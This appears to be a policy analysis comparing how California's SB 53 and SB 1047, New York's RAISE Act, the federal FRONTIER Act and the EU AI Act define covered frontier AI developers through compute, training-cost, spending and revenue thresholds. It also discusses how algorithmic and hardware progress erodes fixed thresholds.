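California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but sets none for training cost. An expert group that Newsom set up after the veto had advised that monetary cost is "difficult to calibrate across different developers", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The estimates for GPT-4 illustrate the difficulty, ranging from $40 million to $800 million depending on what they count. The group thought compute was the best of the cost measures, but only as an easy first filter.

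The committee therefore added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million, to spare small start-ups. Anthropic had recently mentioned the same amount in its own proposal. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawfare explains that most of the duties apply only to developers above that threshold, but those below it still have to publish basic information about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

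New York took longer to drop cost thresholds. Its original RAISE Act set two minimums for a developer's compute spending, $5 million on any one frontier model and $100 million on all its models together, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The $5 million minimum was probably meant for distilled models, which the original act also covered, because any model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost far more. For other models, the act repeated SB 1047's two thresholds. A reader's comment on *RTFB the RAISE Act* pointed out that the act would not cover a run costing $99 million, and that cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay under the limit. At the October 2025 contract price, a developer could already have done so by raising utilisation to 50 per cent, which reduces the cost of 10^26 FLOP to $95 million.

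Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost tests and adopted California's revenue threshold. One reason was that the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Another was that a common definition makes it easier for companies to comply in both states. The amendments also dropped distilled models, so cheaply copying the abilities of a covered model no longer brings a developer under the act.

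Revenue is easier to check than cost, and a company usually knows it before training starts. But a revenue threshold can cover different companies than a cost threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) observes. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no customers could rent enough H100s at $2 an hour for seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and California would require only the basic disclosures from it.

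The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, returned to using spending as a threshold. It defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. For very large developers, which would also need independent safety assessments, the amounts were $5 billion and $10 billion. Counting all development spending avoids having to divide research costs between models. However, the bill counts what a company has paid even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. A developer that bought 32,500 H100s at $31,000 each for one run of 10^26 FLOP would reach the $1 billion threshold with that purchase alone, while renting them for the run would cost $140 million. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest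 AI bills yet*).

| Law or bill | Compute | Cost at $2 per H100-hour | Test in money | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | run costs over $100 million | state agency, compute only |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | none | European Commission |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | run and total spending over $100 million | legislature |
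| California SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | revenue over $500 million | legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | revenue over $50 million and spending of $1 billion in three years | federal official, upward only |

### Where officials got their numbers

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says in the Assembly committee's analysis that the companies the bill covers "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" to train the most advanced models. He gives no source, but the claim is reasonable for the largest runs. A model just over the threshold cost about $140 million in rent, and xAI's Grok 4, released the same year, cost about $700 million. The figure would be too high for some leading models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions.

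The analysis also quotes a projection from the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from 30 countries helped to write. The report projected that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as models had in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. GPT-6 Astra, the largest 2026 model with a public compute estimate, used 45 times as much as GPT-4. The projection for 2026 was therefore too high by about a factor of two, unless a larger model is missing from the record. It implies growth of 4.6 times a year, which is so close to Epoch AI's measured trend that the report very likely extrapolated from that trend.

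The 2030 figure looks harder to reach. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost about $295 billion on H100s at $2 an hour. If chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 each year from 2024, the cost falls to $27 billion by 2030. That is still nearly three times what OpenAI's spending projections imply for all its final training runs in a year.

The committee's analysis at one point gives the threshold in the wrong units, describing it as access to 10^26 operations per second, which would take about 100 billion H100s. The bill itself refers to the total number of operations.

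Much of this evidence comes from Epoch AI. The Center for Data Innovation uses Epoch AI's count of models above 10^26 FLOP to criticise the threshold. *The Closing Window* takes its range for algorithmic progress from two publications by Epoch AI researchers and from Scher, who used Epoch AI's compute estimates. Epoch AI publishes its methods and corrects its mistakes, but an error in its database could affect both sides of the policy debate, so agreement between two policy papers is weak evidence that a number is right.

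### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

As chips get cheaper, more developers can train models above a fixed compute threshold. When the Biden administration first used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in a 2023 executive order, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which may be far behind the frontier by then.

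In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar objection to a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said Anthropic had written the bill. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The objection has some force on compute cost alone, because many start-ups could afford $19 million, though most of Silicon Valley does not train large models.

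Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach a dangerous ability with less compute than the threshold. V4-Pro took a tenth of the compute in California's definition, although DeepSeek judged it to be only three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. SB 1047's dollar test would have made this problem worse. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost threshold could only have risen with inflation. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million bought 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, it would buy 8 × 10^26 by 2030, so the bill could have failed to cover a model trained with several times the compute threshold.

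*The Closing Window* applies this argument to an international agreement that would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can watch, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions less likely to hold. Governments could lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters, but that would no longer work once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well.

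One H100 running for a year does about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/8,000 of 10^26. How soon such a run could match today's 10^26-FLOP model depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, which is disputed. If it falls by a factor of 3 a year, a single chip could match that model in about eight years. At a factor of 10 a year it would take four years, and at 60 just over two. These rates may not hold for such small runs, since some of the largest known gains depend on scale.

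### Adjustable thresholds and rules for the largest developers

One solution is to let officials change the numbers. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. An earlier draft of SB 53 required the state's attorney general to update the definition every year. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only sends the legislature annual recommendations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The July version of the FRONTIER Act required an official to consider advances in efficiency and changes in training costs, but allowed only increases. Raising the threshold helps start-ups that would cross it using cheap chips, but does nothing about dangerous models that fall below it.

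The Center for Data Innovation would rather have a federal body define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. This deals with both problems in principle, but a developer can't be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. The European approach compares a model with the most advanced ones, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer because newer models are better at it.

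The other reply is to concentrate on the largest developers. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to relying on size because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". That is a good objection to both bills as means of preventing harm, but SB 53 has a more modest aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to produce evidence about risks for later policy. The largest developers usually reach new abilities first, so governments can use their disclosures as early warning about models that smaller companies will soon be able to afford.

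If methods improve threefold a year and chips keep to their trend, the cost of training a model with a given ability falls from $140 million to $14 million in about 18 months. At Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, it takes about ten months. California's Department of Technology reports once a year, so it would have time for only one or two reports before companies with a tenth of the budget could train a similar model.
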